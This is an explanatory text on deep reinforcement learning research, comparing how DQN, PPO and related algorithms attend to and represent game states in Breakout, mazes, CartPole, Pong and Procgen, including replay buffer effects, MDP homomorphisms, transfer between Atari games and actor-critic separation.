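Their main observation fits the Breakout profiles, in which A2C and PPO agents both gave about 20% of their attention to the bricks and both withstood the recolouring. It is also compatible with smaller differences that only show up across many agents. In Pong, for example, Beylier and colleagues saw A2C agents attend more to the opponent's score early in training than agents trained with the other three algorithms, a difference that someone looking at a few masks would probably miss.

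### The size of the replay buffer

The four algorithms differ in many ways, so the main experiment can't isolate the difference that leads agents to attend to the bricks. In a revised version of the paper, Beylier and colleagues tested one candidate, the replay buffer, which only DQN and QR-DQN have. They trained both algorithms on Breakout with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps, using three agents for each size.

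In DQN agents, attention to the bricks was about 60% with the two large buffers and about 25% with the small ones, close to the level of A2C and PPO. Agents with small buffers also lost fewer points when the bricks changed colour, although scores in the normal game were similar.

Varying the buffer size gives stronger evidence than comparing algorithms, because the loss, the learning rate and the kind of output stayed the same. The doubt about comparing a Q-value with a policy output therefore doesn't apply. A Q-value output doesn't by itself make a network put most of its attention on the bricks. The weakness of this comparison is that three agents per buffer size allow only a rough estimate of how much the results vary between runs.

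Beylier and colleagues had expected the effect because a buffer lets the network learn many times from rare but informative events, such as particular arrangements of bricks. This needs some refinement, because a larger buffer doesn't increase the number of times that the network uses an average step. In their settings, DQN draws 32 stored steps for every four new ones. A step stays in a buffer of $M$ steps until $M$ newer ones have arrived, and in that time DQN makes $M/4$ draws. If it trains on one batch per draw, the expected number of uses is

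$$\frac{M}{4}\cdot\frac{32}{M}=8$$

whatever the size of the buffer. What the size does change is how long those eight uses are spread out, and which other steps appear in the same batch.

At four frames per step, a buffer of 100 steps holds less than seven seconds of play, and a buffer of a million steps holds about 18 hours. In seven seconds the ball crosses the screen several times, but the wall hardly changes. All 32 steps in a batch from the small buffer therefore show nearly the same bricks, so the network can't use the bricks to explain why some steps are worth more than others. A batch from the large buffer mixes full walls with nearly empty ones, so the bricks become a good predictor of the points still to come. The researchers note that a small buffer also brings the training data closer to on-policy data.

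Variety in the wall can't be the whole explanation. A2C and PPO's attention to the bricks stayed low even though they trained on 100 games in parallel, and a batch from those games contains many different walls once the games have diverged. Either the age of the stored experience matters as well as its variety, or the critic learns about the bricks from the parallel games, but the actor's output reflects little of what it learns. Training A2C with fewer parallel games and measuring the critic separately would help distinguish these explanations.

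The buffer had a weaker effect on QR-DQN, and the researchers suspect that other factors contribute to its sensitivity to the bricks. One may be that QR-DQN learns to predict the whole distribution of returns, and the number of bricks left may be a good predictor of how widely the returns spread. Another may be that QR-DQN drew batches of 64, so it used each step about 16 times instead of 8. Neither possibility has been tested.

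*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* had already tested a DQN agent in Breakout with buffer sizes of 50,000, one million and five million. Relevance on the tunnel increased in all three cases. With the smallest buffer, the increase began earlier, was more gradual and ended at a lower level, while with the largest it came late and abruptly and ended highest. The researchers attribute the delay to the many clumsy early games that a large buffer still holds, and the low final level to the small buffer's lack of experience from late in the game. They measured relevance on the tunnel, so their result doesn't replicate the one for the bricks, but in both experiments a larger buffer went with more relevance on the wall area.

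Even a large buffer may contain too few examples of a rare situation. The same paper describes a trained agent that had lost the ball with few bricks remaining and failed to launch a new one. Its paddle was half hidden at the right-hand edge of the screen and could move no further, but the network kept selecting the action to move right because the image didn't change. Relevance on the paddle had dropped to a minimum. Only a random action could end the deadlock. The researchers think the agent had seen too few nearly empty walls in training to learn what to do.

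### Other differences between the agents

Beylier and colleagues define an algorithm as the learning rule together with its usual settings, and the settings differed considerably.

| Setting | A2C | PPO | DQN | QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0007 | 0.00025 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Replay buffer (steps) | none | none | 100,000 | 100,000 |
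| Batch from the buffer | none | none | 32 | 64 |
| Steps between target updates | none | none | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Guo and colleagues had shown that the discount factor changes what PPO agents attend to. A reward 50 steps away keeps 36% of its value with a factor of 0.98, which PPO used here, and 61% with 0.99. Bricks that PPO would hit much later therefore counted for less in its training. But A2C used the same factor as the value-based agents and still gave the bricks only about 20% of its attention, so the discount factor doesn't explain the difference between the value-based and policy-gradient agents. The learning rate might, because both value-based algorithms had lower rates than both policy-gradient ones, and nobody varied the rate separately.

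The network architecture can also determine whether an agent attends to the wall at all, so it matters that Beylier and colleagues kept it the same. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* compared three networks trained with DQN on Breakout. DeepMind's smaller 2013 network, with two convolutional layers, took about five epochs longer than the 2015 network to focus on the ball and paddle, but eventually put more relevance on the tunnel than the 2015 network did. A third network had all three convolutional layers of the 2015 version but no hidden layer between them and the output. It focused on the ball and paddle very early but never on the tunnel. It also played worse than humans, returning only about three balls out of four. The hidden layer thus seems to matter for the longer-term strategy, though it is hard to tell from this one change whether the added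 depth or the large number of added weights is responsible.

The profiles are also limited to the four objects that Beylier and colleagues measured in Breakout. They would not include any attention to the display of remaining lives, which some of Guo and colleagues' PPO agents attended to. They also can't include distances or speeds, which don't belong to any one set of pixels. If an agent responds to the gap between ball and paddle, this would appear in the profile as separate attention to each object.

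The profile also doesn't show whether two algorithms have learned different features or weight the same features differently. In the example with two hidden units, the bricks received 45% of the attention. Suppose further training changes only the output weights, so that unit A's relevance falls to 0.2 and unit B's rises to 0.8. The bricks' share then rises to 75%, although both units still respond to the same pixels. To find out whether the hidden layers differ, a researcher has to give both networks the same states and compare the activity in those layers.

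## A maze: how DQN and PPO represent the same states

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained DQN and PPO on the same maze, showed both networks every position in it and compared the activity in their hidden layers. Both agents solved the maze. Positions that play the same role in the task produced similar activity in DQN's network, whereas in PPO's network the positions with similar activity were those that call for the same move.

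### A symmetry in a 2×2 grid

The theory behind this comparison describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, a discount factor, the reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that this action leads to state $s'$.

Halvagal and colleagues' smallest example is a grid of four squares. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and the only reward is at the goal in the top right corner. From the bottom left corner, the agent can reach the goal by going up and then right, or right and then up. The two routes are mirror images across the diagonal from start to goal.

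An MDP homomorphism makes this kind of redundancy precise. It maps an MDP to a smaller one that merges equivalent states and actions without changing the rewards or the transitions. Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, give the two conditions:

$$\bar R(\sigma(s),\alpha_s(a))=R(s,a)$$

$$\bar T(\sigma(s')\mid\sigma(s),\alpha_s(a))=\sum_{s''\in\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(s'))}T(s''\mid s,a)$$

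The bars mark the smaller MDP. The map $\sigma$ assigns each state to a merged state, and $\alpha_s$ renames the actions, possibly differently in each state. The first equation requires equivalent state-action pairs to earn the same reward, and the second requires them to have the same chance of reaching each merged state. The sum in the second equation adds up the probabilities of all the original states $s''$ that belong to the same merged state as $s'$.

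In the grid, $\sigma$ merges the bottom right and top left corners into a single "middle" state. Moving up from the bottom right and moving right from the top left both reach the goal, and $\alpha_s$ maps both moves to "forward". They give the same reward and reach the goal with the same probability, so both equations hold. Moving left from the bottom right and moving down from the top left both return to the start, and $\alpha_s$ maps both to "back".

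From the start, moving up leads to the top-left square, and moving right leads to the bottom-right square. Both squares belong to the same merged state, so the sum in the second equation is 1 for either move, and both moves count as "forward". The smaller MDP has three states instead of four.

Equivalent pairs have the same optimal Q-value. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, "up" in the bottom right corner and "right" in the top left corner both have a Q-value of 1, and the start has a value of 0.99. An agent can also solve the smaller MDP and convert the solution into a policy for the original one. Van der Pol and colleagues do this by dividing the probability of each merged action equally among the original actions. "Forward" then becomes "up" in the bottom right corner, "right" in the top left corner, and an even chance of either at the start.

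### Bisimulation and grouping by best action

Bisimulation is an older way to decide which states are equivalent, and it doesn't rename actions. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997), Dean and Givan group states so that, for each action, all states in a group have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups. To preserve the value of a policy, the states in a group must also earn the same rewards.

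The two middle squares fail this test, because "up" reaches the goal from one and runs into a wall from the other. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, extended Dean and Givan's approach to cover such symmetries. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, says the extended approach is powerful because it can rename actions differently in different states.

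*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that still use bisimulation as a training target, by turning it into a distance between states and training the network to place states with similar rewards and transitions close together. DQN and PPO have no such term in their loss, so any symmetry in their representations is a by-product of learning the task.

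A third option is to group states by their best action. In the grid, the best action is up in the bottom right corner and right in the top left corner, so this grouping separates the two symmetric squares. At the start, up and right are equally good. If the agent breaks the tie by choosing up, the start is in the same group as the bottom right corner, although the start is two steps from the goal and the corner is one step away.

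Grouping states by best action discards information that an agent may need for learning. Suppose a corridor has two doors, each leading to a room where the best action is to walk forward. The reward is 10 points in one room and 1 in the other. An agent that treats the two rooms as the same state cannot learn which door is better.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, compare five such groupings. Groupings that preserve all optimal Q-values are safe for Q-learning, but one that preserves only the best action can lead Q-learning to a suboptimal policy. In their example, each state had a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter, and the grouping by best action kept only the horizontal position. This grouping shrank the problem the most, but planning with it on new versions of the task gave a suboptimal policy.

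PPO's representation isn't necessarily defective. Walsh and colleagues studied agents that can't distinguish the grouped states at all, whereas PPO's network responds to those states with similar but not identical activity, so later layers can still use the differences. PPO also adjusts its policy directly, and Walsh and colleagues note that such methods may work even with the coarsest grouping.

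### Representational similarity analysis

Two networks trained separately have no matching units, so a researcher can't compare unit 17 in one with unit 17 in the other. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by comparing pairs of states within each network. If $z(s)$ is the activity that state $s$ produces in a layer and $\bar z$ is the average over all states, the similarity of two states is the cosine

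$$\mathrm{sim}(s,s')=\frac{(z(s)-\bar z)\cdot(z(s')-\bar z)}{\lVert z(s)-\bar z\rVert\,\lVert z(s')-\bar z\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the two states move the layer's activity away from the average in the same direction, and −1 if they move it in opposite directions.

Here is an invented example with three states and a layer of two units. The activities are (5, 4) for A, (5, 5) for B and (2, 3) for C, so the average is (4, 4). A and C look almost identical before the subtraction, with a cosine of 0.95. Subtracting the average changes the three states to (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−2, −1). The cosine is then 0.71 for A and B but −0.89 for A and C. The subtraction matters because activities in these layers can't be negative, which makes all the uncorrected cosines high.

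Halvagal and colleagues computed this similarity for every pair of states, then averaged it over three sets of pairs: those equivalent under the homomorphism, those with the same best action, and all pairs, as a baseline.

### The two patterns in the maze

The maze is a grid version of a labyrinth of branching corridors that other researchers had built for mice. The agent has four moves, and walking into a wall leaves it where it is. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. An episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal.

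Both networks had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, followed by two fully connected layers of 128 units. DQN had one output per action, while PPO had separate policy and value outputs that shared these layers. Both algorithms used the same learning rate and batch size, but PPO trained for four million steps and DQN for 10,000 episodes, or at most two million steps.

In a branching maze, two dead-end branches that split off at the same junction can be equivalent. An agent at the end of either is equally far from the goal, but it may have to go left from one and right from the other. DQN's fully connected layers represented equivalent states more similarly than the average pair of states, and the effect increased with the states' depth in the maze. Similarity between states with the same best action was close to average. In PPO's fully connected layers, states with the same best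 action were more similar than average, while equivalent states were roughly average.

The two groupings overlap, so one result might have been a side effect of the other. Of all pairs of states, 2.4% are equivalent and 30% have the same best action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% also have the same best action, but only 5% of the pairs with the same best action are equivalent.

PPO's result can't come mainly from equivalent states, since only 5% of the same-action pairs are equivalent. The 62% figure makes DQN's result less certain. But if sharing an action were enough to make DQN represent two states similarly, the much larger set of same-action pairs would also have been above the baseline, and it wasn't.

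The 62% also makes PPO's result slightly surprising. Suppose PPO's network made every same-action pair 0.5 more similar than every other pair, whether or not the states were equivalent. Equivalent pairs share an action in 62% of cases and the average pair in 30%, so the similarity of equivalent pairs should be 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16 above the baseline. It stayed near the baseline, so either the increase for same-action pairs is much smaller than 0.5, or it is smaller when the states are also equivalent.

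### Why the outputs might produce these patterns

A plausible explanation lies in the numbers the networks have to output. DQN's outputs differ much more with distance from the goal than with the direction of the best move. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best move in a state 20 steps from the goal has a Q-value of $0.99^{19}=0.826$, walking into a wall 0.818, and moving away from the goal 0.810. An equivalent state in the opposite branch has the same three values assigned to different moves, so each move's Q-value differs by at most 0.016 between the two states. In a state five steps from the goal, the highest Q-value is 0.961, even if the best move is the same.

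PPO's policy output, by contrast, depends mainly on which move is best. Equivalent states in different branches can need completely different outputs, since a well-trained policy might put 97% on "left" in one branch and 97% on "right" in the other. States with the same best move need nearly the same output, however far they are from the goal.

Given this explanation, DQN may be encoding only the distance to the goal, not whether states are equivalent. Equivalent states are always the same distance from the goal, so a network that encodes only distance would represent them similarly. It would also represent non-equivalent states at the same distance similarly, such as two positions in branches of different lengths. Comparing equivalent pairs with the average pair can't distinguish these possibilities, but comparing them with non-equivalent pairs at the same distance could.

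The explanation also doesn't account for PPO's value output. The value of a state doesn't depend on which move is best, yet states with the same best move still produced similar activity in the part of PPO's network that predicts value. The shared layers below it may cause this, because they are also trained on the policy's errors.

A low cosine also doesn't prove that PPO's network fails to represent the symmetry. Suppose one hidden unit is active when the agent should go left and another when it should go right. A state in one branch gives the activations (1, 0), and its equivalent in the opposite branch gives (0, 1). Their cosine is 0, but swapping the two units turns one pattern into the other, so the network has captured the mirror relation exactly.

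Mathematicians call a mapping with this property equivariant, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way. Van der Pol and colleagues built policy networks that are equivariant by design, so that mirroring the state swaps the probabilities of the mirrored actions. These networks learned faster than ordinary ones on CartPole, a grid world and Pong. Halvagal and colleagues suggest testing for equivariance by fitting a matrix $W$ such that $z(\sigma(s))\approx W z(s)$, where $\sigma(s)$ is now the mirrored state, but they leave this for later work. Their result shows that PPO doesn't give equivalent states similar activity, but without this test we can't conclude that PPO hasn't learned the symmetry.

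### On-policy learning with Q-values

DQN and PPO also differ in the data they learn from. DQN trains on a replay buffer, and in Beylier and colleagues' Breakout experiments, the buffer's size affected how much DQN attended to the bricks. Perhaps the old experience in the buffer, rather than the Q-values, leads DQN to represent equivalent states similarly.

To separate these two possibilities, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third algorithm, Deep SARSA(n), which learns Q-values from the current policy's own play. The name SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action. In its basic one-step form, the target for $Q(s,a)$ is

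$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next. DQN uses the highest Q-value in the next state instead, whether or not the agent takes that action. SARSA(n) is therefore value-based like DQN and on-policy like PPO. If the replayed data causes DQN's pattern, SARSA(n) should look like PPO, and if the Q-values cause it, SARSA(n) should look like DQN.

The researchers used a smaller maze for this test, with four levels of branching instead of six, and started each episode at a random position. They also retrained DQN and PPO under these conditions. Representations of equivalent states became more alike than the baseline in SARSA(n) and DQN, but not in PPO. Representations of states with the same best action became clearly more alike in PPO and moderately more alike in the other two. Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the value-based objective is the main reason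 equivalent states come to be represented alike.

The test shows that the pattern doesn't require off-policy data. It is less conclusive about which part of value-based learning matters, because SARSA(n) differs from PPO in its outputs and exploration as well as its loss. To help SARSA(n) learn, the researchers also rewarded it for progress towards the goal. Equivalent states are equally far from the goal, so these extra rewards are the same for them and may make their representations more similar. But the extra rewards can't fully explain the pattern, because DQN showed it in the larger maze, where the only reward was at the goal.

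DQN's same-action similarity is also moderate here, whereas it was near the baseline in the larger maze. The two algorithms seem to differ in emphasis, and the size of the difference depends on the task.

Halvagal and colleagues also tracked the similarities during training. At first, similarity rose broadly in both networks. Each network then kept the kind of similarity typical of its algorithm and lost much of the rest. The patterns were visible before the agents reached their best performance, so they do not require further training after the task is solved.

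### CartPole and Pong

The maze has an exact list of equivalent states, but CartPole and Pong don't, so the researchers picked one obvious symmetry in each. They also didn't know the best action in every state, so they used the action the trained agent chose.

In CartPole, the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, so a pole falling left and its mirror image, a pole falling right, need opposite pushes. Halvagal and colleagues compared how the networks represented 500 random states and their mirror images. In both networks, states with the same action had high similarity and states with opposite actions had negative similarity, so DQN and PPO did not differ as clearly as they did in the maze. However, only DQN represented mirrored states as more alike than random pairs.

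CartPole is a useful test despite the weaker contrast, because mirrored states normally require opposite actions. Their similarity in DQN's network therefore can't be a side effect of sharing an action, as it might partly be in the maze. However, PPO's actor and critic were separate networks in CartPole, while in the maze they shared most of their layers.

For Pong, the researchers used trained agents from a public collection and flipped the screen vertically. DQN's representations of mirrored screens were only slightly more alike than those of random pairs, and its representations of screens with the same action were no more alike than the baseline. PPO's representations of mirrored screens were not more alike, but those of screens with the same action were, though only in the last layers and most of all at the policy output.

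PPO's policy output determines the action, so similarity there is unsurprising. Its absence in the earlier layers is more informative. The researchers suggest that convolutional filters, which each cover a small part of the screen, may have trouble encoding a symmetry of the whole picture. A flipped screen can also contain things that never occur in the game, such as a score display at the bottom, and the network's response to these could hide some of the similarity.

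Halvagal and colleagues also gave the maze to the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a text prompt, in six formats. In all six, the model's activity was similar for positions with the same best move. Its activity was clearly more similar for equivalent positions than for other positions at the same depth only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree.

### Transfer between Atari games

If DQN's network represents the symmetry of a game, this might help it learn another game with a similar symmetry. The link between a picture and an action is more specific to one game, so less of what PPO's network learns should transfer. Halvagal and colleagues tested this prediction on Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong, with DQN, QR-DQN and PPO.

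Each agent trained on one game for ten million steps, then on another game with a new, randomly initialized output layer. The baseline agent trained only on the second game. The table gives the change in average return over the last 200 episodes, with three random seeds per condition.

| First game → second game | DQN | QR-DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | +0.75 | +0.54 | −0.41 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | +1.30 | +0.39 | −0.07 |
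| Breakout → Pong | +0.91 | +0.16 | −3.98 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | −5.89 | −1.39 | −4.17 |
| Breakout → Space Invaders | +0.01 | +0.84 | −0.55 |
| Pong → Space Invaders | +0.89 | −1.50 | +1.10 |

DQN did better after pretraining in five of the six cases, though one of the gains was practically zero. QR-DQN did better in four and PPO in one. This matches the predicted order, but most of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. In Breakout, for instance, DQN's return rose from 4.15 to 4.90 after pretraining on Pong, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.4. The clearest gain was also in Breakout, where DQN's return rose from 4.15 to 5.45 after pretraining on Space Invaders.

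Two of the published entries also contain errors. PPO's return in Pong fell from 2.12 to −1.67 after pretraining on Breakout, a change of −3.79, but the paper lists −3.98. For QR-DQN from Breakout to Space Invaders, the paper lists a gain of 0.84, but the returns it gives are 4.15 with pretraining and 21.65 without, which is a loss. The 4.15 matches DQN's baseline in Breakout, so it is probably a copying mistake.

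Pretraining on Space Invaders had the largest effect on DQN, halving its return in Pong from 11.78 to 5.89. Halvagal and colleagues point out that Space Invaders looks roughly the same when left and right are swapped, whereas Pong's symmetry is between top and bottom.

But the same change occurs between Breakout and Pong, where DQN gained slightly from transfer both ways. It also gained from transfer from Pong to Space Invaders. A change in the direction of symmetry therefore doesn't reliably prevent transfer, and something else about Space Invaders may have made it a poor preparation for Pong.

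PPO's results in Pong are also hard to interpret because its agents were still far from playing well. Without pretraining, their return was only 2.12, against 20.7 for the PPO agents of Schulman and colleagues. Their returns varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.9. A better-tuned PPO might transfer differently.

When the agents instead trained on the first game for 200 million steps, the benefit disappeared and transfer was mostly neutral or harmful. The researchers suspect that the long training had reduced the networks' plasticity, their ability to learn something new. This result comes from only one seed, but it suggests that any advantage for DQN depends on when pretraining stops.

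They also trained agents on rotated screens. DQN's returns stayed close to those of agents trained on normal screens, while PPO's returns changed more. The researchers interpret this as further evidence that DQN encodes the structure of the game. The test measures how well each algorithm learns from rotated screens, not how a trained agent would respond if its screen suddenly rotated.

### Earlier transfer experiments

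Other experiments make it doubtful that value-based agents generally transfer well. Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, trained two relatives of DQN on ten Atari games each and moved every network to the other games in its set. They measured the area under the learning curve on the new game, as a fraction of the area for an agent without pretraining:

$$r=\frac{\text{area with pretraining}-\text{area without}}{\text{area without}}$$

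An $r$ of −0.5 means that the pretrained agent collected half as much reward over the course of training.

With DQV, an algorithm that learns both $V$ and $Q$, all nine pretrained networks transferred to Pong did worse than one trained from scratch, with $r$ between −0.47 and −3.08. With DDQN, a closer relative of DQN, six of nine did worse, although pretraining on Boxing helped ($r$ = 0.94). In most other games, pretraining made little difference to DDQN. Transfer also depended on direction. Pretraining DQV on Boxing helped it on Fishing Derby ($r$ = 0.55), but pretraining it on Fishing Derby hurt it on Boxing ($r$ = −0.89).

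Sabatelli and Geurts didn't use Breakout or Space Invaders, so their results don't directly contradict the table. Their results show that learning Q-values is not enough for a network to transfer, and that Pong is a difficult target even for value-based agents.

Policy-gradient agents can also benefit from pretraining on another game. In *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an A3C agent pretrained on Pong earned much higher rewards in Breakout during most of its training than an agent trained from scratch, though both ended at a similar level. Pretraining slightly hurt PPO on the same pair of games. The A3C agent saw specially processed frames, so the difference between A3C and PPO may come from the input.

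Experiments with other sets of games gave mixed results too. In *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), ordinary pretraining helped in only 5 of 12 new Atari games. In *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation* (2018), which used Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Demon Attack, ordinary pretraining often slowed learning. A similar style of play, as in Pong and Breakout, didn't clearly help either. A shared symmetry is at most one of many things that determine whether a network transfers.

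Halvagal and colleagues describe their transfer result as a correlation. DQN represents equivalent states similarly and transfers somewhat better than PPO, but the algorithms differ in many other ways that could affect transfer. The researchers propose training PPO with an additional loss that makes its representations of equivalent states similar. If transfer then improved, the representation would be a likely cause.

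*Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) reports a similar experiment in simulated control tasks. Its policy-gradient agents explicitly learn a homomorphism along with the policy. Without image augmentation, they beat a strong competing algorithm, DrQ-v2, in tasks where the homomorphism is easy to learn, such as CartPole and a pendulum. What they learned also transferred to new tasks in the same domain. So a policy-gradient agent can learn to treat equivalent states alike when its training encourages this. However, these agents have additional networks, and according to the paper, the extra capacity may give them an advantage.

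Halvagal and colleagues have no formal theory that predicts which symmetries an algorithm's network will encode. For methods they haven't tested, such as the actor-critic algorithm SAC, researchers would have to train the network and measure its representations.

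## Actor and critic: what each keeps from the observation

PPO and A2C learn a policy and a value estimate at the same time, often in one shared network, as PPO did in the maze. The two outputs may need different information from the same picture.

In Ninja, for example, the agent moves right past bombs and platforms and earns 10 points at the goal. The game is part of Procgen, a benchmark that generates each level from a random seed. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) shows two levels that open with the same layout, one on a black background and one on blue. Moving right is the best first move in both, but a trained PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, the opening state has a value of $10\times0.999^{24}=9.76$ points in the first level and $10\times0.999^{50}=9.51$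 in the second. The critic therefore has to distinguish two states that the actor can treat as the same.

### How value prediction could lead to memorization

The screen shows only part of a level, so the opening layout doesn't reveal the level's length. To predict the two values correctly, the critic has to use a detail that identifies the level, such as the background. This works in training because the same 200 levels repeat. If the actor and critic share layers, the policy also has access to the background features and may learn to associate them with particular moves. On a new level, the background then triggers the wrong moves.

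The last step is the least certain, since the policy output can give little weight to features it doesn't need.

Raileanu and Fergus tracked PPO's value estimate through a Ninja level. The estimate from a network trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal, as the true value does, but the estimate from one trained on 10,000 levels did not. This is good evidence that the network trained on 200 levels had memorized their lengths.

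They also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels per game. The agents with more training levels scored higher on new levels and had larger value errors, which Raileanu and Fergus count as support for their argument. But this correlation could appear even if the critic never harmed the actor, because more levels are harder to memorize and also give the policy more varied practice.

### Separate networks with an advantage output

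Their remedy, DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), trains the critic as a separate network. The policy network gets a second output, which predicts the advantage of the chosen action, and training raises

$$J_{\text{DAAC}}=J_\pi+\alpha_s S_\pi-\alpha_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[(A_\theta(s,a)-\hat A)^2\big]$$

Here $J_\pi$ is PPO's policy objective, $S_\pi$ is the entropy bonus, and $\hat A$ is the advantage estimated using the critic. The weight $\alpha_a$ was 0.25.

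The advantage depends much less on level length than the value does. Wasting one step at the start of the Ninja levels loses about 0.0098 points in the short level and 0.0095 in the long one, a difference of 0.0003, compared with a difference of 0.25 between the two levels' values.

A second version, IDAAC, also trains a small network to guess from the policy network's features which of two frames in an episode came first, and trains those features to make the guess fail. The features should then carry little information about the number of steps left.

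The table gives average scores after 25 million steps, as a percentage of PPO's. PPG (phasic policy gradient) is an earlier variant of PPO that also separates actor and critic but periodically trains the actor's network to predict value as well.

| Algorithm | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

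More than half of DAAC's gain on new levels comes from two games, BigFish and Plunder. Without them, its average would be about 130. In Plunder, DAAC raised the score from 5.2 to 20.7 on new levels, but also from 6.1 to 22.5 on training levels, so it mostly helped the agent learn the game in the first place. Heist fits the memorization argument better, because DAAC scored lower than PPO on its training levels (5.2 against 7.1) but higher on new ones (3.3 against 2.5).

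Raileanu and Fergus also tested two intermediate designs. One kept the separate critic but had the policy network predict value instead of the advantage. The other used a single network for the policy, the value and the advantage. DAAC beat both in most games. The first design also had a separate critic, so a better value estimate can't fully explain DAAC's lead.

They did not test separate networks without any extra output, relying instead on the original PPG study, in which such networks made no progress on many tasks. They argued that the policy's own training signal is too noisy for the network to learn good features from images.

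### Measuring what each network keeps

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the information in the actor's and critic's features. They trained PPO, PPG and DCPG (a variant of PPG that trains its critic on delayed targets) on Procgen, with both shared and separate networks. With shared networks, the actor and critic used the same features $Z$ and differed only in their output layers, while with separate networks each learned its own features, $Z_A$ and $Z_C$. They also trained agents on four control tasks in Brax, a physics simulator, but only with separate networks, so the comparison between the two designs comes from Procgen alone.

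Their measures use mutual information, which states how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose half the frames come from level 1 and half from level 2. If a hidden unit is active in every frame of level 1 and in none of level 2, the information is $\log 2=0.69$. If it is active in 80% of level 1 frames and 20% of level 2 frames, the information is 0.19. If it is active equally often in both levels, the information is 0.

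Hidden layers have many units with continuous activity, so Garcin and colleagues estimated the information from distances between neighbouring data points. They used 4,096 steps of each trained agent's play on its training levels. $L$ is the level, $V$ is the discounted reward the agent went on to collect, $A$ is its action, and $Z'$ is the features one step later. The table shows how the separate PPO networks differ from the shared one.

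| Measure | What a high value makes possible | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | telling which training level a frame belongs to | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | predicting the reward to come | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | telling which action the agent took between two frames | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | telling consecutive frames from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

The actor's features thus contain more information about the action and less about the level. They contain almost no information about which frame comes next, while the critic's features contain far more about both the next frame and the level. Garcin and colleagues say the actor specializes in information relevant to the action, and the critic in information about value and dynamics, meaning how one state follows another.

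The difference in action information is partly built into the architecture, because the actor's features feed directly into the action probabilities. The actor's 37% rise in value information is more surprising, since separate PPO doesn't train the actor's network to predict value.

These measures show what information the features contain, as does a model fitted to predict the ball's height from a hidden layer. They don't show whether the policy relies on that information.

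### Why the best features may be incompatible

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an imaginary assembly line. An agent accepts or rejects parts one at a time and earns a higher reward for correct decisions. Accepting a defective part ends the episode early. Garcin and colleagues define the best features for an output as those that allow the lowest loss with the fewest distinct feature states.

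The actor needs only two feature states, "accept" and "reject". Knowing the current one doesn't help predict the next part, so $I(Z;Z')$ is zero. The critic needs a separate state for each possible value, and the value depends on how many parts are left.

If a correct decision earns 1 point and there is no discounting, a perfect inspector's value equals the number of remaining parts. With two parts left, the value is 2 whether the current part is good or defective, so the critic's features merge the two cases even though they require opposite actions. An actor limited to these features would do best to reject everything, because that never ends the episode early.

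The differing actor and critic maps of Greydanus and colleagues suggest that a real network can carry both kinds of information if it has enough units. Garcin and colleagues found that extra size didn't remove the disadvantage of sharing, even though the conflict should matter most when the network is small. They trained PPO networks with about 0.6 to 4.8 million parameters, and the separate version outperformed even a shared network with four times as many parameters.

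They measured sample efficiency by the return on the training levels after 25 million steps, and generalization by the return on new levels. Separating PPO's networks improved both. The scores appear only in plots.

To connect level information with generalization, they give an upper limit on the difference between an agent's average return on training levels and on all levels:

$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}$$

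Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels and $D$ is twice the largest possible size of a state's value. If the actor's features contained no information about the level, the gap could not be positive. Because of the square root, the 20% reduction in PPO lowers the limit by only about 11%. The true gap may also be far below the limit.

### What the later results confirm and change

Garcin and colleagues confirm that a critic's features contain more information about individual levels than an actor's. When PPO trained the actor and critic as separate networks, the actor's features held 52.3% of the level information available in the observations, and the critic's held 88.4%. When the two shared a network, the shared features held 65.2%.

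However, separating PPO's networks also changed how often each trained on the same data. The shared network made three passes over each batch of play, whereas the separate actor made one and the critic made nine. With fewer passes, the actor has less chance to memorize levels, so some of the drop from 65.2% to 52.3% may come from this change in training.

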